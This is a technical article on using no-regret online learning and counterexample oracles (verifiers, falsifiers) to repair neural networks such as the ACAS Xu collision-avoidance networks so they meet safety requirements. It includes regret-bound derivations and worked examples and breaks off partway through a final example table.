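# No-Regret Online Learning for Robust Training with Counterexample Oracles

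## Robust training as a game between a learner and a source of counterexamples

Robust training means fitting a model so that it meets a stated requirement at every input in some region, including inputs unlike any in its training set. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite dataset covers it. One way to handle this is to treat training as a game with many rounds. In each round, a learner proposes parameters and an opponent answers with an input where the requirement fails. If at least one side chooses its moves with a no-regret algorithm (an online learning rule with a guarantee on its cumulative loss, defined below), a theorem limits how badly the resulting models can violate the requirement. The main use considered here is safety repair, in which an engineer tries to modify a trained network that breaks a rule on some inputs so that it follows the rule on all of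 them.

### The repair problem

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers trained 45 small neural networks, under 3 megabytes in all, as a possible replacement. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft (a distance, two angles, and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

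Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten requirements for these networks. The simplest concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the clear-of-conflict score must be at most 1,500. Write θ for the network's parameters, x for the five inputs, and X for the set of inputs that fit this description. The violation function is then

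g(θ, x) = (clear-of-conflict score at x) − 1500.

Zero or below means the network satisfies the requirement at x. A value of 40 means it overshoots by 40 points. The repair problem is

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X,

where J is a performance loss, such as the original training loss or the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, put repair in this form and identified it as a case of robust optimisation, the branch of optimisation in which a constraint has to hold for every value of some uncertain quantity. They use the opposite sign. Their satisfaction function is non-negative when the network complies, so it equals −g, and where they minimise over x one should read "maximise g".

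A model is robustly feasible if g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X, and ε-feasible if g(θ, x) ≤ ε for every x in X. With ε = 10, an ε-feasible aircraft network could give clear of conflict a score of at most 1,510. Online methods generally find ε-feasible models, which Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) call ε-approximate solutions in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*. They also show how to remove J from the problem by adding the constraint J(θ) − t ≤ 0 for a guessed target t, checking whether a feasible θ exists, and finding the best t by binary search. Most of the theory therefore concerns feasibility alone.

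Another of the ten requirements, φ2, covers the same encounters and says that clear of conflict must not receive the highest of the five scores, so here g is the clear-of-conflict score minus the largest of the other four. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They add that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A repair method enforces the formula it is given even when that formula is wrong.

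### Oracles, and the tools that play them

The theory describes both sides of the game through oracles, which are procedures one can call without knowing how they work. A counterexample oracle takes a model and returns any input where the requirement fails, or reports that none exists. A worst-case oracle must return the input with the largest violation; Ben-Tal and colleagues use the older name "pessimization oracle". On the learner's side, a training oracle takes fixed inputs, or weights on inputs, and returns a model that does well on them. Ben-Tal and colleagues' version either returns a model that meets the constraints up to ε at the given inputs or correctly reports that no model meets them exactly.

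A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, that proves there are none. A falsifier also searches for counterexamples and is usually much faster, but it can miss them. The standard falsifier is projected gradient descent, which starts from many candidate inputs, moves each in the direction that increases the violation, and projects it back into X after every step. Boetius and colleagues found that this method sped up repair considerably on a small digit-recognition network. On the aircraft networks, it generally found no counterexamples, although those networks demonstrably violated φ2.

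Reluplex and the more recent Marabou and α,β-CROWN are verifiers. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN usually starts by searching for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes a guaranteed bound on the requirement over the whole of X by replacing each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it. If the bound is too loose to show whether the requirement holds, it splits X into smaller boxes, where straight lines fit better, and tries again on each. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which the theory's oracles never do.

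Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, which makes them plain counterexample oracles. Worst-case oracles are rarer. Boetius and colleagues built one by modifying the verifier ERAN to keep searching until it found the largest violation, and α,β-CROWN can do the same in its minimisation mode by minimising −g. Exact verification is NP-complete, and *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes current verifiers as tractable only for networks far smaller than any modern foundation model, so every call to such an oracle takes a lot of computation.

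The training oracle is the shakiest of these idealisations. For a neural network its role falls to ordinary gradient training with a penalty for each violated constraint, and a failed training run cannot show that no good model exists. Boetius and colleagues give some idea of the gap using linear regression models for database lookup, where a quadratic programming solver is a true training oracle. Under the tighter of two error limits, the exact solver produced compliant models in 72% of cases and the gradient-based repair tool SpecRepair in 58%. The remaining 28% were beyond repair by any method. (SpecRepair had only two rounds per model in that comparison, so the cap may explain part of the difference.)

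### The usual loop

Most repair methods in use combine these parts in the same way:

1. Run a verifier or falsifier on the current model to find a counterexample.
2. Add the counterexample to a list.
3. Retrain: minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for the inputs on the list only.
4. Verify the new model on all of X. If the verifier finds another counterexample, go back to step 2; otherwise stop.

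The scheme came from program synthesis, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that it works surprisingly well on many different problems, given that it pairs an imprecise learner with a formal verifier. Current versions often use several sources of counterexamples. For example, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) adds inputs from three falsifiers and a formal solver to its training set.

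If the loop stops, the result is as good as one could ask. The last model satisfies the requirement everywhere, because the verifier has just proved it. It is also optimal: it minimises J under the constraints on the list, and the full problem has all of those constraints and more, so no robustly feasible model can do better. (If the training step finds only a local minimum, the optimality is local too.)

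It is harder to determine whether the loop has to stop. Boetius and colleagues settled this for some classes of model but left it open for the most important class. Every row of the table except the last assumes a worst-case oracle.

| Model | Requirement and input region | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Linear requirement on a closed polytope | Yes |
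| Linear classifier, single ReLU neuron | Linear requirement on a box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded region | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | No |
| Any model, with a verifier that returns an arbitrary counterexample | Any | No |

When g is linear in x, its largest value over a polytope lies at a corner. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the oracle eventually returns one that is already on the list. The current model satisfies the requirement at every listed input, so the largest violation is at most zero and the loop stops. The argument for a single neuron is similar. Its output only rises or only falls as one input changes, so one can move from any worst input to a corner without reducing the violation. In a network with several layers, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the parameters change, so this argument no longer shows that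 the loop stops.

On an unbounded region, the loop can continue forever while the parameter diverges, as a one-parameter example shows. Take g(θ, x) = 1 − max(0, θ − x) − max(0, −θ), with x any real number and performance loss J(θ) = max(0, −θ). The value θ = −1 satisfies the requirement everywhere at a loss of 1. Suppose training starts at θ = 0, where the loss is zero. The oracle can return x = 0, and the trainer can fix this violation at zero loss by moving to θ = 1. The oracle then returns x = 1, the trainer moves to θ = 2, and so on. Each retraining picks a zero-loss value that satisfies the requirement at every listed counterexample but violates it at larger x, so θ moves further from the solution θ = −1.

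Practical requirements nearly always have bounded regions, so this example does not apply to them. Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless looping in their experiments. With a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample, the loop repaired φ2 in all 34 aircraft networks they tried, each within three hours, and the median repaired network still gave the same advisory as the original on 99.6% of a large grid of inputs. This is good evidence that the loop works on small networks, but without a bound on the number of rounds, an engineer cannot tell during a run how many more it will need.

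Two papers from November 2026 avoid the open case but do not resolve it. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses the loop to find certificates that the trajectories of a dynamical system converge, and checks each candidate on a finite grid. If the trainer always satisfies the requirement with some margin at every listed point, each rejection adds a new grid point, so the loop stops by the time the grid runs out. Preciado states that the trainer in the experiments, which takes a fixed number of gradient steps, is not guaranteed to do this. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do not use fine-tuning, which they say forfeits any guarantee of termination, and they prove termination for controllers that assign one action to each of finitely many cells. All of these positive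 results depend on a finite set of corners, grid points or cells.

### Regret

A regret bound needs no such finite supply. In online learning, the learner commits to a choice θₜ in round t, then sees the input xₜ, and suffers the loss g(θₜ, xₜ). Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight:

R_T = Σ g(θₜ, xₜ) − min over θ of Σ g(θ, xₜ).

Suppose there are only two candidate models, A and B, and three inputs, with these violations:

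| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The learner starts with A and then always plays whichever model did better on the previous input. The opponent sends x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn. In round one, A loses 2. B did better on x₁, so the learner plays B in round two and loses 1 on x₂. A did better on x₂, so the learner returns to A and loses 1 on x₃. The total is 4. Playing A throughout would have cost 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and playing B throughout −2 + 1 − 1 = −2. The regret is therefore 4 − (−2) = 6, or 2 per round. B is the best choice in hindsight even though it fails at x₂, because the benchmark adds up losses over rounds and a good result in one round can offset a violation in another.

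A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret divided by T tends to zero, whatever inputs arrive (for randomised algorithms, the guarantee also depends on what the opponent sees before moving). The classic example is online gradient descent, in which the learner takes a small step after each round to reduce the loss from that round, then moves back into the allowed set if the step has left it. When the losses are convex in θ and the allowed set is convex, its regret is at most GD√T, where G bounds the size of the gradients and D is the diameter of the allowed set. The bound on regret per round is therefore GD/√T, which falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the bound.

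If some robustly feasible model exists, its total loss is at most zero on any sequence of inputs, so the learner's average violation over the rounds is at most R_T/T. This bound is useful, but it applies to a changing sequence of models, each evaluated only on the input from its own round.

### The game

To make a statement about all inputs, the theory treats g as the payoff of a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The learner picks θ to minimize g(θ, x), and the opponent picks x to maximize it. A pure strategy is a single model or input, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them. The learner uses a mixed strategy by drawing a model at random from the distribution. Each side's best response is its optimal choice against the other's current strategy. A worst-case oracle therefore computes the opponent's best response, and an ideal training oracle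 computes the learner's.

The pure value of the game is the smallest worst-case violation that a single model can achieve. In the table above it is 1, which model B achieves. The mixed value is the smallest worst-case expected violation that a mixture of models can achieve, and it can be lower. Drawing A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 gives expected violations of −0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 on the three inputs. No mixture does better, because an opponent who sends x₂ with probability 0.4 and x₃ with probability 0.6 gives both models an expected violation of −0.2. The mixture therefore satisfies every constraint in expectation, although each model violates one. Input x₂ still causes a violation 60% of the time, when B is drawn.

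In the usual loop, neither side runs an algorithm with a regret bound. Ben-Tal and colleagues have the opponent run one while a training oracle responds, and *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) allows online algorithms on both sides. Whichever side learns, the method's usefulness for repair depends on what the regret bound guarantees about the final model and how many calls to the verifier and the trainer that guarantee requires. The final model may be an average or a mixture rather than a network that the learner trained, so the guarantee may not apply to any single trained network.

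## A learner that updates online against counterexamples

Suppose first that the learner has the regret bound, and that the verifier returns an input xₜ on which the learner's current parameters θₜ fail. This is close to the usual loop, except that the learner takes one small step per counterexample instead of retraining on the whole list. The guarantees assume that g is convex in θ for every input, which is true for a linear model with a linear requirement but generally false for a neural network. With several requirements, g can be the largest violation, because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

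### Online gradient descent

With G and D as before, and a closed convex set of allowed parameters, online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced in this general form, makes the update

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − η∇ₜ).

Here ∇ₜ is the gradient of g(θ, xₜ) at θₜ, η is the step size, and Π maps a point to the nearest point in the allowed set.

The regret bound comes from tracking the squared distance between θₜ and some fixed model u in the set. Projection never takes a point further from u, so

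‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨∇ₜ, θₜ − u⟩ + η²G².

A convex function lies above its tangents, so g(θₜ, xₜ) − g(u, xₜ) ≤ ⟨∇ₜ, θₜ − u⟩. Substituting this and rearranging gives

g(θₜ, xₜ) − g(u, xₜ) ≤ (‖θₜ − u‖² − ‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

When one adds this up over T rounds, the intermediate distances cancel and the right-hand side is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The step size η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most GD√T. This is the derivation in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019). It requires knowing T in advance. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) avoids this by using the shrinking steps D/(G√t), which raises the bound by a factor of 1.5. (No algorithm can beat GD√T by more than a constant factor in the worst case.)

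The proof holds for any sequence of inputs, even if the verifier inspects θₜ before choosing xₜ, as a verifier always does. Pokutta and Xu (2021), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, point out that deterministic algorithms such as online gradient descent keep their regret bounds against an opponent that sees the current model, while randomized algorithms generally lose theirs. A learner that faces a verifier should therefore be deterministic.

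### Guarantees with a worst-case oracle

Let v be the pure value of the game, u a model that achieves it, and θ̄ the average of θ₁, …, θ_T. If the verifier is a worst-case oracle, the following chain of inequalities bounds the averaged model's violation at every input.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| maxₓ g(θ̄, x) ≤ maxₓ (1/T) Σ g(θₜ, x) | g is convex in θ |
| ≤ (1/T) Σ maxₓ g(θₜ, x) | The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima |
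| = (1/T) Σ g(θₜ, xₜ) | xₜ is the worst input for θₜ |
| ≤ (1/T) Σ g(u, xₜ) + R_T/T | Definition of regret |
| ≤ v + R_T/T | u violates the requirement by at most v at any input |

With online gradient descent, the averaged model's worst-case loss is therefore within GD/√T of the best possible. Pokutta and Xu prove a more general version in which the opponent also runs an online algorithm, and the bound adds the opponent's regret to the learner's. If the opponent is an exact worst-case oracle, its regret is at most zero.

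Averaging turns out to be unnecessary in this arrangement. The smallest of T numbers is at most their mean, so

minₜ maxₓ g(θₜ, x) ≤ (1/T) Σ maxₓ g(θₜ, x) ≤ v + R_T/T,

where the second inequality repeats the last three rows of the table. At least one of the models that the learner actually proposed meets the same bound as the average. The engineer also knows which one, because the oracle has already found the largest violation of each. (It need not be the last one, so the learner has to save its best model as it goes.) The average, on the other hand, is a new model, and checking it takes another call to the verifier. The best-iterate argument also uses convexity only through the regret bound, whereas the averaging argument needs it a second time in the first row.

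This argument requires a worst-case oracle. With an ordinary counterexample oracle, the violation recorded in a round could be tiny even though the model fails badly elsewhere, so the model with the smallest recorded violation might not be a good one. If the worst-case oracle is slightly imprecise but always comes within δ of the largest violation, both guarantees weaken by only δ.

The same bound can also prove that a repair is impossible. If the allowed set contains a robustly feasible model, the average recorded violation is at most R_T/T, which is at most GD/√T. A higher average proves that no such model exists. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* uses this test and returns either an ε-feasible model or a certificate of infeasibility.

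### Guarantees with any counterexample

Worst-case oracles are rare, so a guarantee that accepts any counterexample is more useful in practice. The engineer must set a tolerance ε and ask the verifier for either an input whose violation exceeds ε or a proof that none exists. An ordinary verifier can do this by checking g(θ, x) − ε ≤ 0 instead of g(θ, x) ≤ 0.

Suppose a robustly feasible model u exists, and let the step size be η = ε/G². In each round that produces a counterexample, g(θₜ, xₜ) > ε and g(u, xₜ) ≤ 0, so by convexity ⟨∇ₜ, θₜ − u⟩ > ε. Putting this into the distance inequality gives

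‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² < ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2ηε + η²G² = ‖θₜ − u‖² − ε²/G².

Every counterexample therefore reduces the squared distance to u by more than ε²/G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, so there are fewer than (GD/ε)² counterexamples. On the call after the last counterexample, the verifier proves that the current model has no violation above ε, and the loop stops with a single ε-feasible model after at most ⌈(GD/ε)²⌉ calls. If the verifier returns more than (GD/ε)² counterexamples, the allowed set contains no feasible model.

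The regret bound gives the same limit on the number of counterexamples more quickly. After T counterexamples the learner's total loss exceeds Tε, while its regret against u is at most GD√T, so Tε < GD√T and T < (GD/ε)². The distance argument also limits how far the repaired model can be from the original. Suppose the learner starts from the original model, at distance d from the closest feasible model. It never gets further than d from that feasible model, so it finishes within 2d of where it started. When the performance loss J is the distance from the old parameters, the repaired model's J is therefore at most twice the smallest feasible value. The bound on the number of calls also improves, to (Gd/ε)², and the allowed set no longer has to be bounded.

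A counterexample with violation kε reduces the squared distance by at least (2k − 1)ε²/G², so the loop will tend to finish sooner if the verifier happens to return large violations. A true worst-case oracle is mainly useful when the requirement may be impossible to meet. In that case the tolerance-based loop may only establish that no feasible model exists, while the best-iterate guarantee available with a worst-case oracle still yields a model close to the best achievable.

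This argument is essentially the classic mistake bound for the perceptron, a linear classifier that changes its weights w only when it misclassifies an input z. It adds z to w if the correct label y is +1 and subtracts z if y is −1. Suppose every input has length at most R, and some unit vector u classifies them all with a margin of at least γ > 0, meaning y⟨u, z⟩ ≥ γ. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many inputs there are.

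To get this from the argument above, take g = −y⟨w, z⟩. Its gradient has length at most R. At a mistake g is at least 0, while the good weight vector has g ≤ −γ everywhere, so the gap between them is at least γ where it was previously ε. The perceptron starts at w = 0, a distance of 1 from the good vector. Substituting R, 1 and γ for G, D and ε gives (R/γ)². (The perceptron uses a step size of 1 and not γ/R², but when w starts at zero the step size only rescales w, which leaves its classifications unchanged.)

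As in the perceptron case, the learner can reach exact compliance if some model satisfies the requirement everywhere with margin γ. With a step size of γ/G², the learner can accept any counterexample, however small its violation, and reach a robustly feasible model after at most (GD/γ)² counterexamples.

### A loop that needs a tolerance

Without a margin or a tolerance, the usual loop can run forever even on a very simple problem. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one parameter, θ. The model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the output must not be negative, so the violation function is g(θ, x) = x − θ. The performance loss is |θ|, which is smallest at zero, but the constraint requires θ ≥ 1, so the solution is θ = 1.

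Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, x = 1/6. The trainer moves θ to 1/6, which is just enough to fix that input. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and in general 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, and the trainer moves θ to each counterexample in turn. The counterexamples are all genuine, but their violations shrink towards zero. θ approaches 1/2 and the loop never ends, although the model still has a violation of more than 1/2 at x = 1. If the verifier had returned x = 1 first, training would have finished in one round.

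A tolerance of ε = 0.01 rules this out. Once θ has reached 0.49, no input below 1/2 has a violation above 0.01, so the verifier must return an input from the upper half of the interval. Each retraining now raises θ by more than 0.01, and the loop ends after fewer than 100 counterexamples with θ at 0.99 or above. Online gradient descent does about as well. Since G = D = 1, the step size is 0.01, and every counterexample raises θ by 0.01, whichever input it is. The learner stops at 0.99 after 99 counterexamples, far fewer than the general bound of 10,000.

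The trainer contributes as much to the endless run as the verifier does, because it moves no further than necessary. SpecRepair, the tool that Boetius and colleagues used for retraining, requires each listed constraint to hold with a margin of 0.0001. With that margin, even this awkward sequence of counterexamples would end within 10,000 rounds. This may partly explain why endless runs did not appear in their experiments, though they do not test it.

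### Early-exit and worst-case verifiers in practice

Those experiments used the usual loop, not online gradient descent, but they are good evidence on whether worst-case counterexamples are worth the effort of finding them. Boetius and colleagues ran their modified version of ERAN in two modes, early-exit (stopping at the first counterexample) and worst-case. They also tried two falsifiers, projected gradient descent and a global search called SpecAttack. In those runs, they switched to the early-exit verifier once the falsifier found no more counterexamples. The table gives the number of successful repairs.

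| Networks | Instances | Worst-case verifier | Early-exit verifier | Gradient falsifier first | SpecAttack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (φ2) | 34 | 28 | 34 | Not reported | 34 |
| Digit recognition | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Database index, first stage | 50 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Particle collision | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

On the aircraft and digit networks, the worst-case verifier usually needed fewer rounds, as expected if larger violations are more informative. But each call took so much longer that the early-exit verifier was faster overall in most cases, and the worst-case verifier ran out of time on six aircraft networks and two digit instances. On the two smaller kinds of network, the choice of verifier rarely changed the running time by more than 30 seconds. Repairs there failed when retraining could not remove the counterexamples it was given. Accuracy after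 repair was nearly the same with either verifier.

The gradient falsifier was the fastest option for 35 of the 50 digit instances, and the early-exit verifier for 13. The falsifier ran about ten times faster than the verifier and could still find larger violations, so it offered some of the benefit of a worst-case oracle in less time. SpecAttack was also about ten times faster than the verifier on the aircraft networks, but the speedup for the whole repair was smaller. It sometimes increased the number of rounds or slowed the final verification.

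All of these networks are small. The digit network has one convolutional layer and one hidden layer, and each of its repairs covered only 25 images. Worst-case search will probably compare even less favourably on larger networks, since it has to search the whole region, while an early-exit verifier can stop early. For a learner with a tolerance, the obvious approach is to use a fast falsifier until it stops finding violations above ε, then switch to an early-exit verifier. The (GD/ε)² bound still applies, because it limits the total number of counterexamples, whichever tool finds them.

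### Retraining on every past counterexample

Online gradient descent uses each counterexample once and then forgets it. The usual loop keeps them all, which makes it resemble another online algorithm, follow-the-leader. In each round, follow-the-leader plays the model with the smallest total loss on all the inputs so far:

θₜ₊₁ = the minimiser of g(θ, x₁) + … + g(θ, xₜ).

It sounds like the more sensible method, but its regret can grow linearly. *Online Learning* gives an example that fits the present game well. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and let g(θ, x) = xθ with x also between −1 and 1. Only θ = 0 satisfies the requirement at every input. Suppose the first input is −0.5, which is there to prevent ties. The total loss is now −0.5θ, so the learner moves to θ = 1. A worst-case oracle returns x = 1, the total becomes 0.5θ, and the learner jumps to θ = −1. The oracle returns x = −1, the learner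 jumps back, and this continues forever. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while θ = 0 would have lost nothing. Its regret after T rounds is at least T − 1.5, and every model it proposes from round two onwards has the largest violation possible. (The average of these models does approach zero, but the regret bound cannot be used to show it.)

The trouble is that the learner moves too far. If it could see each input one round early and play θₜ₊₁ in round t, it would have no regret, by a lemma due to Hannan. Its actual regret is therefore at most the cost of being one round late:

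R_T ≤ Σ [g(θₜ, xₜ) − g(θₜ₊₁, xₜ)] ≤ G Σ ‖θₜ − θₜ₊₁‖.

So retraining on everything has low regret if one more counterexample hardly changes the result. This holds when each loss is α-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as the quadratic (α/2)‖θ‖². After t rounds, the total loss curves steeply enough that a new input can move its minimiser by at most G/(αt). Summed over T rounds, this gives a regret of at most (G²/α)(1 + ln T), and *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) halves this bound with a sharper analysis. The regret per round therefore falls almost as fast as 1/T.

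Violation functions are often linear in θ, so they have no curvature. The standard remedy is to add a regulariser such as ‖θ − θ₁‖²/(2η), which penalises distance from the starting point. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) explains that this makes the total strongly convex even when the losses are not. A new counterexample can then move the model by at most ηG, and a suitable η gives a regret of at most GD√(2T). In the alternating example with η = 0.01 and θ₁ = 0, the learner alternates between 0.005 and −0.005. Its total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 50, compared with 9,999 for plain follow-the-leader. When the losses are linear and the learner never reaches the edge of the allowed set, regularised follow-the-leader is the same algorithm as online gradient descent with a constant step size.

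The strength of the regulariser has to suit the number of rounds. If a penalty is added once and never strengthened, the learner can keep making moves of the same size, and the bound on regret per round levels off at about ηG². Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₁‖² to every round's loss, as ordinary weight decay does in effect, makes the regret logarithmic. But because this is regret on the penalised loss, the bound on the average violation falls only to about λD²/2, however long the loop runs.

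Follow-the-leader has an important precedent in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. A policy trained only on the expert's runs makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations the expert never encountered, so it has no training data for them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) addresses this with an algorithm called DAgger (for dataset aggregation). Each round, DAgger runs the current policy, collects from the expert the right action for each situation the policy reached, adds these answers to the dataset, and retrains on the whole dataset.

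"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" analyses DAgger as follow-the-leader, where the loss in each round is the current policy's average error in the situations it brings about. For strongly convex losses, the regret per round tends to zero. The best-iterate argument then applies again. Since the best round is at least as good as the average round, some policy in the sequence performs nearly as well in its own situations as the best single policy does on all the collected data. In a kart-racing game, after 15 rounds DAgger had produced a policy that no longer fell off the track, while training on more of the expert's driving brought little improvement. The guarantee covers only average error. A policy could satisfy it and still fail badly in a rare situation, so a safety repair needs a verifier to look for such situations.

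Repair loops also differ from follow-the-leader because they require g(θ, x) ≤ 0 at each listed input, so a good result on one input cannot make up for a violation on another. In the alternating example, the inputs −0.5 and 1 impose the constraints θ ≥ 0 and θ ≤ 0, and the loop finds θ = 0 after two counterexamples.

Such a loop provably stops if the verifier tolerates violations up to some ε > 0. Suppose it rejects θₜ for a larger violation at xₜ. Every later model satisfies the requirement at xₜ, so its violation there differs from that of θₜ by more than ε. Since g changes by at most G per unit of distance, the later model must be more than ε/G away from θₜ. All rejected models are at least that far apart, and a bounded set with n parameters has room for at most (1 + 2GD/ε)ⁿ of them. This argument does not use convexity, so it also covers neural networks with bounded parameters and inputs,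 provided that the trainer satisfies the listed constraints whenever possible. Termination for these networks is open only when the requirement must hold exactly.

The bound is too large to be useful because its exponent is the number of parameters, which is about 13,300 for an aircraft network. According to *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, Mutapcic and Boyd proved a bound of this form for convex problems but saw impressive results in practice. In that paper's portfolio experiments, full re-solving was more efficient on small problems, and gradient updates were faster on large ones. For convex problems, online gradient descent replaces the exponential bound with (GD/ε)², which depends on the number of parameters only through G and D.

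## An adversary that learns while a training routine replies

The two sides can also swap roles. The opponent then runs the online algorithm, moving its input a little each round towards larger violations, and a training oracle returns a model that handles the current input. Each round requires one full call to the training oracle and none to a verifier. This suits problems where training against fixed inputs is easy but searching for the worst input is hard.

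Ben-Tal and colleagues trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos on approximation algorithms for linear programs. The algorithm in that paper keeps a weight on each constraint, combines the constraints into a single easy one, their weighted sum, and looks for a point that satisfies it. It then raises the weights of the original constraints that the point violates, and repeats. The answer is an average of the points. In 1999, Freund and Schapire described such methods as repeated play of a zero-sum game, in which the players' average strategies approach optimal ones if both use no-regret algorithms.

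### Gradient steps on the inputs

Ben-Tal and colleagues' first algorithm allows m requirements g₁, …, g_m, each with its own current input. It assumes that every gᵢ is convex in θ and concave in x, and that the set of allowed models and the input region X are both convex. A linear requirement on a linear model qualifies, because g is then linear in each argument separately. Let G now bound the gradient of each gᵢ with respect to the input, and let D be the diameter of X. For an accuracy ε, the algorithm sets T = ⌈(GD/ε)²⌉ and η = D/(G√T), starts from arbitrary inputs, and repeats two steps T times:

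1. Call the training oracle on the current inputs xᵢ,ₜ. Its reply θₜ satisfies gᵢ(θₜ, xᵢ,ₜ) ≤ ε for every i. If it reports instead that no model meets the constraints, stop and declare the problem infeasible.
2. Move each input uphill: xᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ,ₜ + η∇ₓgᵢ(θₜ, xᵢ,ₜ)), where Π now projects onto X.

If the oracle never reports infeasibility, the algorithm returns the average θ̄ of the T models. For every requirement i and every input x in X,

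gᵢ(θ̄, x) ≤ (1/T) Σ gᵢ(θₜ, x) ≤ (1/T) Σ gᵢ(θₜ, xᵢ,ₜ) + GD/√T ≤ ε + ε.

The first inequality is convexity in θ. The second is the regret bound for online gradient descent with the signs reversed, since the opponent wants large values, and it is the only step that needs concavity in x. The third uses the oracle's promise and the choice of T. The average is therefore 2ε-feasible after at most ⌈(GD/ε)²⌉ calls to the training oracle. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of requirements appears in the bound. (Each requirement has its own opponent with its own regret bound, so adding requirements does not add rounds.)

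A single infeasibility report from the oracle proves that no model is robustly feasible. The report includes m inputs, one per requirement, that no model can handle together, and a robustly feasible model would have to handle them all. Anyone can recheck those m constraints with a different solver. If the pure value exceeds 2ε, no average can be 2ε-feasible, so the oracle must report infeasibility in some round. If the pure value is between 0 and 2ε, either answer is possible.

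In robust linear programming, for example, the constraint is (a + Pu)·θ ≤ b for every vector u of length at most 1, where P is a matrix describing how far the coefficients can stray from a, and θ also has length at most 1. Then D = 2, and G is at most σ, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P, so the bound is 4σ²/ε² calls. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that means solving up to 40,000 linear programs for a guarantee of 0.02.

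That is a lot of linear programs when the exact robust version is itself a tractable convex problem. Ben-Tal and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the exact version is a second-order cone program, which is a harder class and can't be solved with fast specialised solvers such as those for network flows. The usual loop would also lose the structure these solvers need, because it adds a constraint in every round. The case for the method is stronger for semidefinite programs, because their robust versions are NP-hard in general, yet the same algorithm approximates them with on the order of σ²/ε² calls.

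The algorithm as stated only decides feasibility. It can be used to minimise a performance loss J through a binary search over J's target value, but Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan point out in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* that the search is unnecessary if the oracle can minimise J under the current constraints. The constraints on any particular inputs are weaker than the full requirement, so the loss of each θₜ is at most ε above the robust optimum. If J is convex, the same bound holds for the average of the θₜ.

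In *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Oracle-based Robust Optimization*, Besancon and Kurtz (2024) consider the case where the uncertain quantity is a linear cost c·θ, with c in a convex set. In that case, the opponent is performing projected subgradient ascent on the problem of finding the cost vector whose best reply has the highest cost. They propose an alternative that updates the average model directly. In each round it computes a slightly smoothed worst case for the current average, gets the best reply from the oracle, and moves the average part of the way towards that reply. Its bound on oracle calls is also of order 1/ε², and in their experiments it outperformed other oracle-based methods on high-dimensional problems.

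### A case where only the average works

Consider again the requirement on which follow-the-leader failed, xθ ≤ 0 with x and θ both between −1 and 1. Only θ = 0 satisfies it for every x. Here D = 2 and G = 1, so an accuracy of ε = 0.1 gives T = 400 rounds and a step size of 0.1. Suppose the training oracle returns a corner of the allowed set, as many linear solvers do: θ = −1 when x ≥ 0 and θ = 1 when x < 0. The opponent starts at x = 1.

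| Rounds | Input x | Reply θ | Recorded violation xθ | Largest violation of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1, 0.9, …, 0.1 | −1 | −1, −0.9, …, −0.1 | 1 |
| 11, 13, …, 399 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12, 14, …, 400 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |

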